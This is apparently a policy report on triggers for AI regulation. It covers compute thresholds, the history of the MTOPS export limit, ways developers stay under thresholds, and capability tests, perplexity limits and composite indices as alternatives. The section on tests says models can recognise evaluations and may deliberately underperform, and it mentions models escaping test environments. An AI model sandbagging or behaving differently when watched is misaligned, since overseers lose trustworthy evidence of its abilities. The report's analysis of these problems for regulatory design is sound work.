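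A cluster was not a full substitute for a supercomputer, however. Goodman and colleagues estimated that data moved between networked workstations 10 to 100 times less efficiently than inside an integrated machine. Clusters therefore worked best on problems that divide into independent parts, and poorly on some others, such as certain weather models. They were also harder to operate than to build. Two years later, GAO cited these limits in criticising the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, arguing that countries that had struggled with clusters could now buy a better machine.

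MTOPS was also an inaccurate measure of individual computers' performance, because it depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and did not account for the time taken to fetch data from memory. At a meeting in December 1997, government, industry and academic experts found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. Officials and manufacturers had agreed by 2000 that the measure was outdated, but it stayed in use for another five years.

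The 2002 increase showed that a government can also raise a threshold too early. Industry representatives had told the Defense Department that 32-processor servers would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten companies the government had named and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Commerce had not studied the market itself, and officials said they lacked the resources to do so. The other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, kept their threshold at 28,000.

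That group agreed on a replacement for MTOPS in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second, and weights them by processor type. It fits scientific computing better than MTOPS, but it is still a theoretical speed, so limits based on it also become outdated as hardware gets faster. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit again, after the President had sent Congress the report that the 1998 defence act still required.

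### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like the MTOPS limit, a compute threshold for AI becomes outdated unless regulators keep updating it, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that progress in both hardware and algorithms forces such updates. AI thresholds may become outdated faster than the MTOPS limit did. The civilian threshold for Tier 3 rose 27-fold in the six years after January 1996, or about 1.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 500-fold in three and a half years, which is how long the government kept the 7,000 MTOPS limit unchanged.

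The 2002 mistake is also relevant to AI, because regulators depend on companies for most of their information. Even a regulator that updates its threshold every year needs compute totals it can check. Without them, it may only be adopting the industry's forecasts faster.

But MTOPS measured the speed of a machine for sale, which the buyer could move, expand or use in secret for years, while training compute measures work a developer has already done. The training total does not change when faster chips appear. Buyers could get around a limit on each machine's speed by linking ordinary computers, but a training total counts the work of every chip in the cluster. With a training threshold, a regulator also does not have to follow a product into a foreign laboratory to find out who is responsible for it.

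An export control serves little purpose if the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere, so the government kept raising the limit as fast computers spread. A duty to test a model or protect its weights can still reduce the risk from that model even if a foreign rival has a similar one. The spread of a technology is therefore a weaker reason to relax safety duties than to relax export controls.

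The pressure to update an AI threshold may also be weaker. When the MTOPS limit became outdated, it covered ordinary computers, and manufacturers losing sales pressed for a higher one. Developers save money if better algorithms let their capable models fall below an AI threshold, so most of them, with the exception of Anthropic, have little reason to ask for a lower one.

The closest AI equivalent to the old controls was the Biden administration's short-lived export rule for model weights. It exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. This cutoff worked like the Stanford floor and would have risen automatically as open models improved, whereas the President had to approve every increase in the MTOPS limit.

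## Staying under the line: splitting, underreporting and bunching

A training threshold counts the computation done by every chip, so developers cannot get around it by linking ordinary computers, as buyers in the 1990s got around the MTOPS limit. Developers have other ways to stay under the line, so premise 5, that firms cannot do so cheaply, needs to be tested against each one.

Some of these routes are lawful. A developer can train a smaller model or start from a model someone else trained, and if the legal definition leaves the result below the threshold, the developer has no duties. Lawmakers can deal with this by writing better definitions. A developer that leaves a training run out of its reported total, however, has filed a false report. False reporting calls for records, inspections and penalties, because a company willing to misstate its total can do so under any definition.

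### Dividing the training

A developer could spread one training run over several cloud providers so that no provider sees a large run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with splitting a bank deposit into small amounts to avoid anti-money-laundering reports. It cites a RAND model in which the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory look like 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each.

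Splitting a training run across compute providers does not lower the total under a cumulative count like Europe's or California's, which covers all of a model's training wherever the chips are. It only hides the total from anyone watching the providers, so a developer that splits a run whose total exceeds the threshold and reports a figure below it has lied.

Splitting used to slow training badly because distant chips had to exchange data constantly, but newer methods need far less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, which was trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. Those models are small by frontier standards, so for now the method is a bigger problem for a treaty that caps training at 10^24 operations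 than for a law that requires reporting at 10^26.

Cloud providers could detect a split run more easily if they shared information about their customers. SB 1047 would have put duties on compute providers as well as developers, as CSIS notes, but SB 53 applies only to developers. Even a duty on providers would miss companies that own their data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. It concedes that monitoring smaller clusters would be more intrusive and that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

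Dividing the work between companies, by contrast, may lower the legal count. On the California Department of Technology's page, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the definition of a frontier model. The legislature included affiliates in the revenue condition but not in this definition. If two companies each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, the model would be above 10^26, but each company could argue that it had not used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might treat the two as one person, but the wording does not settle the question.

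*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes defining a developer to include every legal entity in a formal partnership. That would cover a joint venture and two subsidiaries of one group, but it would not clearly cover companies that cooperate without a written agreement. The paper leaves crowdsourced training to more detailed standards.

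### Counting narrowly

A company can also reach a low total by interpreting the definition in its own favour. Casper and colleagues describe how it might argue for excluding operations that the training did not strictly need, such as multiplications by zero, even though the chips performed them. It might also argue for excluding work that contributed only indirectly to the final run, such as preparing the data or training an earlier model for the final one to learn from.

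Casper and colleagues propose counting all the compute a developer used on the project before the final system, except compute behind free, openly available resources and compute used only to reduce risks to society. A developer could publish a half-finished model and then build on it as an "open resource", so they would still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months. A developer could also label ordinary training as safety work, so it would have to justify each exemption in a report that an auditor can check.

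Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger the duties. Generating text with a model takes a lot of compute but costs less than paying people to write it. A developer could lower one total by switching from one source to the other, but lowering both would be harder. SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, so a developer could have avoided its duties by staying under either.

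### Building on an existing model

A developer with a model below the threshold could continue training it instead of starting a larger one. This works only if the law does not add together the compute from both rounds of training. The 2023 federal order did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found a clearer gap in SB 1047, which apparently counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 9 × 10^25 would not have been covered.

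Adding up every operation would close the gap, but it would also make regulators track a great deal of harmless work. At the end of 2024 the Hugging Face site listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one go or in several instalments. They derive the figure from a scaling law. Loss varies by about 1% between similar runs, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before one can be confident that it is real. Under the law they use, this takes

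0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up. The EU's line for modified models, at a third of the original compute, is about twice as high.

The 15% rule has a serious weakness because the scaling law behind it describes pre-training, not reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The rule would count none of that compute, although the gain in ability was very large. A percentage threshold therefore works for disguised pre-training but not for reinforcement learning. When the same company does both stages, a law could simply count the reinforcement learning compute in full.

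Another technique, model expansion, enlarges a trained model and continues its training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. An expanded model that took 9 × 10^25 operations in total might thus match one trained from scratch with between 1.1 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators adjust the count for this saving, though they warn that such estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure it.

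### Distilling a stronger model

Distillation has the largest effect on the compute count. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. MiniMA, a distilled model, took one-fiftieth of the compute of the Llama 2 model it learned from. DeepSeek-V3's widely quoted training budget of $6 million can mislead for this reason. According to Casper and colleagues, DeepSeek trained the model partly on outputs of its stronger R1 model, and the budget leaves out the cost of training R1.

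A distilled model's compute can be counted with or without its teacher's, and each method gives bad results for some models. Casper and colleagues would add the teacher's compute to the student's. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, every student would then exceed 10^26, even a weak model trained for a few thousand dollars to sort customer emails. The student's developer may also not know how much compute the teacher took if it bought the teacher's outputs from another company. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate and leave out teachers that anyone can download for free.

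Pistillo and Villalobos would instead assume that learning from a teacher cuts a student's training compute by up to a factor of ten. A student trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations could then count as having used 1.2 × 10^26. This method needs no information about the teacher and keeps very small students under the threshold, but it treats a student that learned a little from its teacher like one that learned almost everything. A rule could combine the two methods by adding the teacher's compute only when the student's own training passes a minimum. New York's original bill had a similar provision with a $5 million floor, but legislators removed it.

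No method of counting training compute captures a developer that trains with less compute and has the finished model use more on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about 100 times the training compute. That is too expensive for a popular chatbot but might suit someone who needs only a few very good answers. According to *Beyond Training*, even the most detailed defence of the EU's threshold leaves open how to enforce rules on inference.

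### Stopping just short

The simplest lawful way to stay under the line is to train with slightly less compute. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is a good metric partly because a developer cannot reduce it without losing capability. That is true, but near the line the loss is small. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, while the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. At those rates, a developer that stops at 10^26 instead of using ten times as much compute gives up about eight and a half months of progress.

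| Planned training compute | Cut needed | Capability lost | Time the frontier takes to gain as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 9% | 0.02 units | 11 days |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 23% | 0.04 units | 1 month |
| 2 × 10^26 | 50% | 0.12 units | 2.6 months |
| 10^27 | 90% | 0.39 units | 8.5 months |

A developer planning a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations can avoid the law if it accepts falling a month behind. A developer planning 10^27 would fall most of a year behind by doing the same, which few leading laboratories would accept. The threshold is therefore much easier to avoid for companies just behind the frontier than for those competing at it.

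Lawmakers could add an anti-avoidance clause, like those in tax law, that lets a regulator disregard steps a company took mainly to escape the law. Such a clause would work well against a group that moves part of a run into a shell company, since the move has no other purpose, but poorly against a smaller or more efficient run. Every developer wants to save compute whether or not a threshold exists, so a regulator could rarely prove that avoiding the threshold was the main motive.

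Besides models above the 10^26-operation threshold, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 (Pistillo and Villalobos). An efficient model just below the threshold would have been covered because of its performance, whatever the developer's motive. The drafters later dropped the clause, which would have left developers without the certainty of a fixed number.

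### Catching false reports

Most audit rules apply only to developers above the compute threshold, so they don't help catch a company that falsely claims to be below it. Illinois, for example, requires audits only of large developers above 10^26 operations. To check claims of being below the threshold, a law would need to impose a light record-keeping duty that starts well below it, perhaps at a third of it, and give a regulator the power to inspect the records.

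In the records that Casper and colleagues describe, the developer would explain each activity's purpose, any use of open resources, any estimates, any claim that the activity only reduced risk, and how it calculated the activity's cost and compute. These figures could then be checked against invoices, electricity use and chip logs. Heim and Koessler add that compute providers can help with such checks, ideally without exposing the developer's commercial secrets.

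California has begun to build its auditing capacity without requiring any developer to use it. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, one recent law creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029. The Governor's November proposals include mandatory verification, which could also cover the compute count if the legislature asks for it.

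Outsiders may learn of an unrecorded training run only from an employee. CSIS found whistleblower protection in most of the frontier AI frameworks it compared, with New York's RAISE Act among the exceptions. California's law has such protection, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. This matters for compute because the people who know the true total often work in data-centre operations or finance and have no role in safety. A protection designed to expose false compute counts would cover them, and contractors too. It would still work only if someone knew the whole total, which is less likely when a company has split the work between teams or firms.

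### Do AI models bunch below 10^25 or 10^26?

If many developers were stopping short, models would pile up just under the legal figures. Economists call this bunching, and they measure it by comparing the number of firms just below a threshold with the number that the rest of the size distribution would predict:

excess = (observed number − expected number) / expected number

Public data on AI models do not show bunching below either threshold, but it would be hard to detect in these data if it existed. Published counts mostly cover models *above* a threshold, so they are no help in finding a cluster just below it. There are also very few models. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 15 new models a year for each factor of ten in compute, or only 2.3 a year between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26. A regulator would have to find at least six in that range in one year before chance became an unlikely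 explanation, since six or more would appear by chance in only about 3% of years.

Outside estimates are also too rough for a band this narrow. On the backslashN thread, Vladimir_Nesov guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, he concluded that several of these models were probably below 10^26, which would make his guess at least three times too high for them. Estimates are difficult partly because outsiders have to guess what numerical precision a developer used. Chips usually perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many, so the same chips running for the same time can produce very different totals.

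Anthropic's disclosure is weak evidence against bunching at 10^26. A company trying to stay just below the threshold would have many models slightly under it, but Anthropic says many of its 2026 models took considerably less compute. Anthropic also had little to gain from bunching if Nesov is right that its largest models were above the threshold. California's heavier duties fall on the company, and one model above the threshold is enough to trigger them, so keeping the next model below it would save only some of the paperwork.

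Developers report their totals to the European Commission in confidence, so the Commission could look for bunching below 10^25 if it also collected figures from developers under the threshold. But the guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true total, so a cluster of reported figures at 9 × 10^24 could come from smaller runs, favourable estimates or false reports. The Commission would need the underlying records to distinguish between these explanations.

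### Older size thresholds

Banking, environmental and labour law have used size thresholds for much longer than AI regulation has, and lawmakers in those fields have had to respond to firms that stay just under them.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on capital, liquidity and stress tests on American bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. A bank approaching that threshold had reason to postpone growth, or to merge and become large enough to spread the cost of compliance. Regulators averaged a bank's assets over four quarters, so a bank could not escape the rules by shrinking briefly before a reporting date. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, which freed banks near the old threshold but gave banks approaching the new one the same reason to hold back.

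The power to regulate below a threshold helps only if the regulator is willing to use it in time. Congress left the Federal Reserve the power to apply the stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, and the Fed used it to impose a lighter set of requirements. Silicon Valley Bank was in that range when it failed in March 2023.

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source" of hazardous pollutants if it could emit 10 tons a year of one such pollutant, or 25 tons of several combined, when running at full capacity all year. Neighbouring plants under common control count as one. A plant can avoid this status by accepting an enforceable limit, for example on its operating hours, and keeping records to prove that it complies. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source.

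AI law could copy this arrangement. A developer that has enough chips to easily train a model past 10^26 operations but intends to stop earlier would file a binding cap and keep its records open to inspection. Staying under the threshold would remain lawful, and the regulator would know which developers were doing it. The comparison is imperfect, because bunching under an emissions limit partly achieves the law's purpose by reducing pollution, but a developer that stays under a compute threshold can keep making its models more capable with better algorithms.

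From 1995 until 2018, the Environmental Protection Agency's "once in, always in" policy kept a plant classified as a major source even if it cut its emissions after the first compliance date. This stopped plants from moving back and forth across the line, but it took away a reason to pollute less. A similar rule for AI would keep a laboratory covered after it switched to smaller training runs, which makes sense if the laboratory is still at the frontier.

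French labour law is the standard example of bunching. A firm that reaches 50 employees takes on additional duties, including profit-sharing and a staff council with wider powers, and French firms cluster visibly just below that size. As with compute, researchers cannot tell from declared figures alone whether firms stayed small or merely reported being small, so they need payroll records to check. In 2019 France delayed many of the duties until a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row. AI regulators could not copy a delay of that length, because a model would be obsolete before the duties began.

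### Steps, alternative criteria and designation

How far developers will go to stay under a threshold depends on how much crossing it costs. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute is worth an extra $200 million in profit to a developer, after it has paid for the chips, and that the duties above the line cost K million dollars. Staying below pays if the planned run is larger than the threshold by less than a factor of

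x = 10^(K/200)

These figures are invented. If the duties cost $5 million, only developers planning to exceed the threshold by less than 6% would stay under it instead. At $30 million, that margin grows to 41%. At $200 million, which might be the cost of a long wait for a permit, even developers planning to use up to ten times the threshold would stay under it. Light duties at the threshold would therefore discourage avoidance better than most anti-avoidance clauses could.

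Lawmakers could also divide the $30 million into three steps of $10 million at well-separated thresholds. Developers would then hold back only if their planned runs were up to 12% above a threshold. Together, the three ranges cover as many planned runs as the single range did, so just as many developers could hold back. But no developer would cut its run by more than 11%, compared with 29% under the single threshold. The steps would also give the regulator some information about models below the highest threshold.

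Adding criteria makes a threshold harder to avoid only if meeting any one of them triggers the rules, as in Anthropic's June framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must meet both financial conditions to enter the higher tiers, so it can stay out by avoiding either one.

The power to designate models below the threshold addresses the remaining avoidance, because developers can't be sure that a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations will escape regulation. But officials can only designate a model if they know it exists. A regulator that collects information only from developers above the threshold will mostly learn about other models after release, or after something has gone wrong.

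## Capability tests as the trigger

A developer can avoid a compute threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25, without making its model much weaker. Stopping there would not help it avoid a rule based on what the model can do. OpenAI wants a rule of that kind, and in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs asks Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation (Lehane, 2026). Lawmakers would first have to define a dangerous ability, choose a test for it, and decide who runs the test, when, and what score triggers the rule.

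### From a dangerous ability to a score

The closest existing models for such a law are the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, and explains how test results will affect its decisions about developing or releasing a model. The table gives one threshold from each of three companies, as worded in early 2025.

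| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can | What the company then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Stronger protection against theft and misuse |
| OpenAI | give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Sufficient safeguards before release |
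| Google DeepMind | help with high-impact cyberattacks so much that their cost falls by "an order of magnitude or more" | Security for the weights, and a reviewed safety argument before release |

"Counterfactual" here means compared with what the same people could do using the tools available in 2021. None of the three thresholds contains a test score, so the company decides which results meet the threshold. That leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and Anthropic has conceded that one of its thresholds, read literally, already fits Claude Opus 4.7. A law could not simply refer to these frameworks, because a company could then change its legal duties by editing its own document.

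The Frontier Model Forum describes a test that comes close to measuring the danger itself. Novices carry out a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 10 of 40 with it. The measured gain is 15 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

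1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/40 + 0.25 × 0.75/40) = 0.163

or about 16 points. The true gain could therefore plausibly be anything from nothing to 31 points. If the law's line were 10 points, this trial could not settle which side the model was on, and the law would have to say whether the developer or the public bears the doubt. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 430 people in each group. Few developers could run a trial of that size for every model, so most tests use cheaper substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work.

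### Why the scores are hard to trust

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect of them. Evidence since 2025 mostly supports the warning, although some of the problems have workable fixes.

#### Results arrive late

Capability tests require an existing model, so by the time a finished model fails a test, thieves may already have copied its weights or the model may have escaped its test environment.

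Testing at intervals during training reduces the delay. Early versions of the company frameworks called for new tests whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra compute, had grown by a set factor. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that capability rises by 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in compute, which gives an idea of how much a model could improve between tests.

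| Company and year | Growth in effective compute between tests | Capability gained between tests | Time the frontier takes to gain as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 0.12 units | 2.6 months |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 0.23 units | 5 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 0.30 units | 6.6 months |

A test must trigger the duties at a score somewhat below the dangerous one, leaving a margin that Anthropic's original policy called a safety buffer. Scheduling tests by raw operations works poorly for reinforcement learning, because such a schedule would have missed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o1. A legal schedule would also need a time limit, such as a test every three months.

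#### Effort changes the result

Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 4% of its attempts. It will probably fail if a tester lets it try once, but with 50 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96^50, or 87%. The 87% is more relevant for an attacker who can see when a break-in has worked, because that attacker needs only one success. A novice asking for a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which of the 50 answers is right, so the 4% may be closer to the real danger. A law that sets a passing score also needs to fix the number of attempts, because the same model could fall below the score with one attempt and exceed it with 50.

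Tests can also miss abilities that further training would bring out. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. An internal committee reviewed the results and concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" threshold. Testing a model this way gives a much stronger basis for an exemption than testing it as released, and regulators could reasonably demand it for any open-weight model. But a smaller developer may lack the skill to bring out a model's full ability, and would then get a falsely reassuring result.

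#### Models can recognise tests

In a 2025 experiment, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers it thought they were testing it. Anthropic's researchers found that suppressing the internal signals linked to this suspicion made the model misbehave more in some tests.

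The danger for a capability trigger is that a model deliberately does badly on the test. Fine-tuning the model on the tested task is a partial defence, because it rewards the model for doing well. Tests of what a model *tends* to do are more vulnerable to the model recognising that it is being tested, since good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A law that relied only on tests of ability would avoid some of this problem, but would ignore whether a model follows instructions.

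#### Tests wear out

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, was hard when researchers published it in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a legitimate score cannot go much above 93%. Models would have reached a legal threshold of 90% only when the test had almost stopped distinguishing between them.

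Weights & Biases, which sells tools for developing AI, notes that public test questions, or close variants, also often appear in the internet text used to train models, so higher scores increasingly reflect memorization. Secret tests, such as the classified benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, avoid this but leave developers unsure whether their models will be covered. New tests take time to build, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

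#### Companies grade themselves

The developer usually chooses, runs and interprets the tests, although a bad result could delay its product. Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy, but they depend on the company for access. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is more than many auditors can do.

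Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it to. A government could choose and pay the evaluators and receive the unredacted report, which would deal with the secrecy problem without revealing anything to competitors. Lehane backs California's scheme for approving independent assessors but would prefer Congress to require the assessments, so that standards for assessors' skills, security and access are the same everywhere.

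### Perplexity as a shared limit

Tests for dangerous abilities each cover one threat. Another approach is to measure a model's general ability and impose duties or a halt once it reaches a set level. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For every token in a test text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the score uses the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

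perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text continues with four tokens. Model A gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.01. Its perplexity is therefore 0.01^(−1/4), or 3.16, which means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely options at each step. Model B gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.064, so its perplexity is 1.99. Lower perplexity is better. The natural logarithms of the two perplexities, 1.15 and 0.69, are the pre-training loss from the scaling laws, also called log-perplexity.

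Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large dataset. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) provides independent support for a link, finding a nearly linear relation between models' average benchmark scores and how well they compress text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figures OpenAI released with the proposal show a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

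Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed this idea on 30 November. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than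 people AI can get*).

#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the stronger model. This is a convincing objection to using loss as the only measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise concludes from OpenAI's figures that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all the progress in between to later training.

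A developer could also raise a model's loss on purpose. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks adjustments to training could do this at almost no cost and without weakening the model. This is a serious flaw in a legal trigger, because a developer must at least give up some compute to stay below a compute threshold.

He also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic says that flaws in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also cites the point in Anthropic's post that laboratories could use the time under a limit to find better training methods and then advance quickly once the limit loosened.

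Loss is also hard to compare between developers, because it depends on the test text and on how each developer cuts it into tokens. If a model's total error on a text is 900 and the text has 1,000 tokens, its loss is 0.90. An equally good model that cuts the same text into 800 tokens has a loss of 1.125. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can be compared by shape but not by height. A regulator could fix this by measuring error per character on a secret text, but it would also need access to each model before reinforcement learning.

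Choosing the perplexity limit would be harder. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would have taken more than three years at the old rate and takes about five months at the new one. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Nobody can therefore derive a perplexity limit from a known danger, which is also a weakness of compute thresholds.

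One advantage of perplexity over dangerous-ability tests is that a developer can calculate it with little compute at any point in pre-training, long before the model can follow instructions. A regulator could use it as an early warning to decide when to start testing.

### Limits based on a composite index

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. For overall ability, he uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's composite capability index. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal to the European Commission would work similarly.

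A legal threshold on such an index would mark the same level of ability even as algorithms improve, unlike a compute threshold. The index can also replace benchmarks that are no longer useful, because it puts easy old tests and hard new ones on a common scale. But its precision is limited. Suppose a law had set the threshold at 145 points in early 2025. The table uses scores and 90% confidence intervals from Epoch AI.

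| Model | Score | 90% interval | Above 145? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | Uncertain |
| OpenAI o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | Yes |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro covers about four months of progress. That uncertainty is tolerable if crossing the threshold only means more testing. Anthropic's version of the index gives o3 a score of 149, about two points higher than Epoch's, so a law would have to name the organisation whose calculation counts. It would also have to require scores on a fixed set of benchmarks, because the method can estimate ability from any subset and a developer near the threshold could otherwise submit the ones on which its model does worst.

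The larger objection is that general ability is still a proxy for danger. A model can raise its score by improving at mathematics without learning any virology. General ability is a closer proxy than compute because it reflects what the finished model does, but regulatory duties should depend on tests of the dangerous abilities themselves.

Perplexity and the composite indices also disagree about the past year. OpenAI's perplexity figures show a sharp acceleration in 2026, but Epoch AI's index and METR's own do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the gap. METR says it reviewed the note proposing this less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until the disagreement is resolved, a government using perplexity could tighten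 its rules while one using a composite index saw no reason to act.

### Compute decides who tests, results decide the duties

Lehane wants duties to be proportionate to capability and to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not to start-ups far from the frontier. Capability tests alone can't meet both aims, because a start-up would have to pay for the tests even if the results exempted it. A two-stage law would use training compute to select the models to test, then set duties according to the results. This keeps Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a first filter and defines the second step.

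The chance that such a law finds a dangerous model is the chance that the model exceeds the compute threshold, times the chance that tests then identify it as dangerous. In the invented screening example earlier in this report, the threshold selected 8 of 10 dangerous models and tests identified 7 of those 8, so the law found 0.8 × 0.875, or 70%. Lowering the threshold until it selected all ten would raise this to 87.5%, but would require 15 more tests at $200,000 each and about three more audits at $2 million each, roughly $9 million in all. If tests identified only half of the dangerous models, the law would find five of the ten even with the lower threshold.

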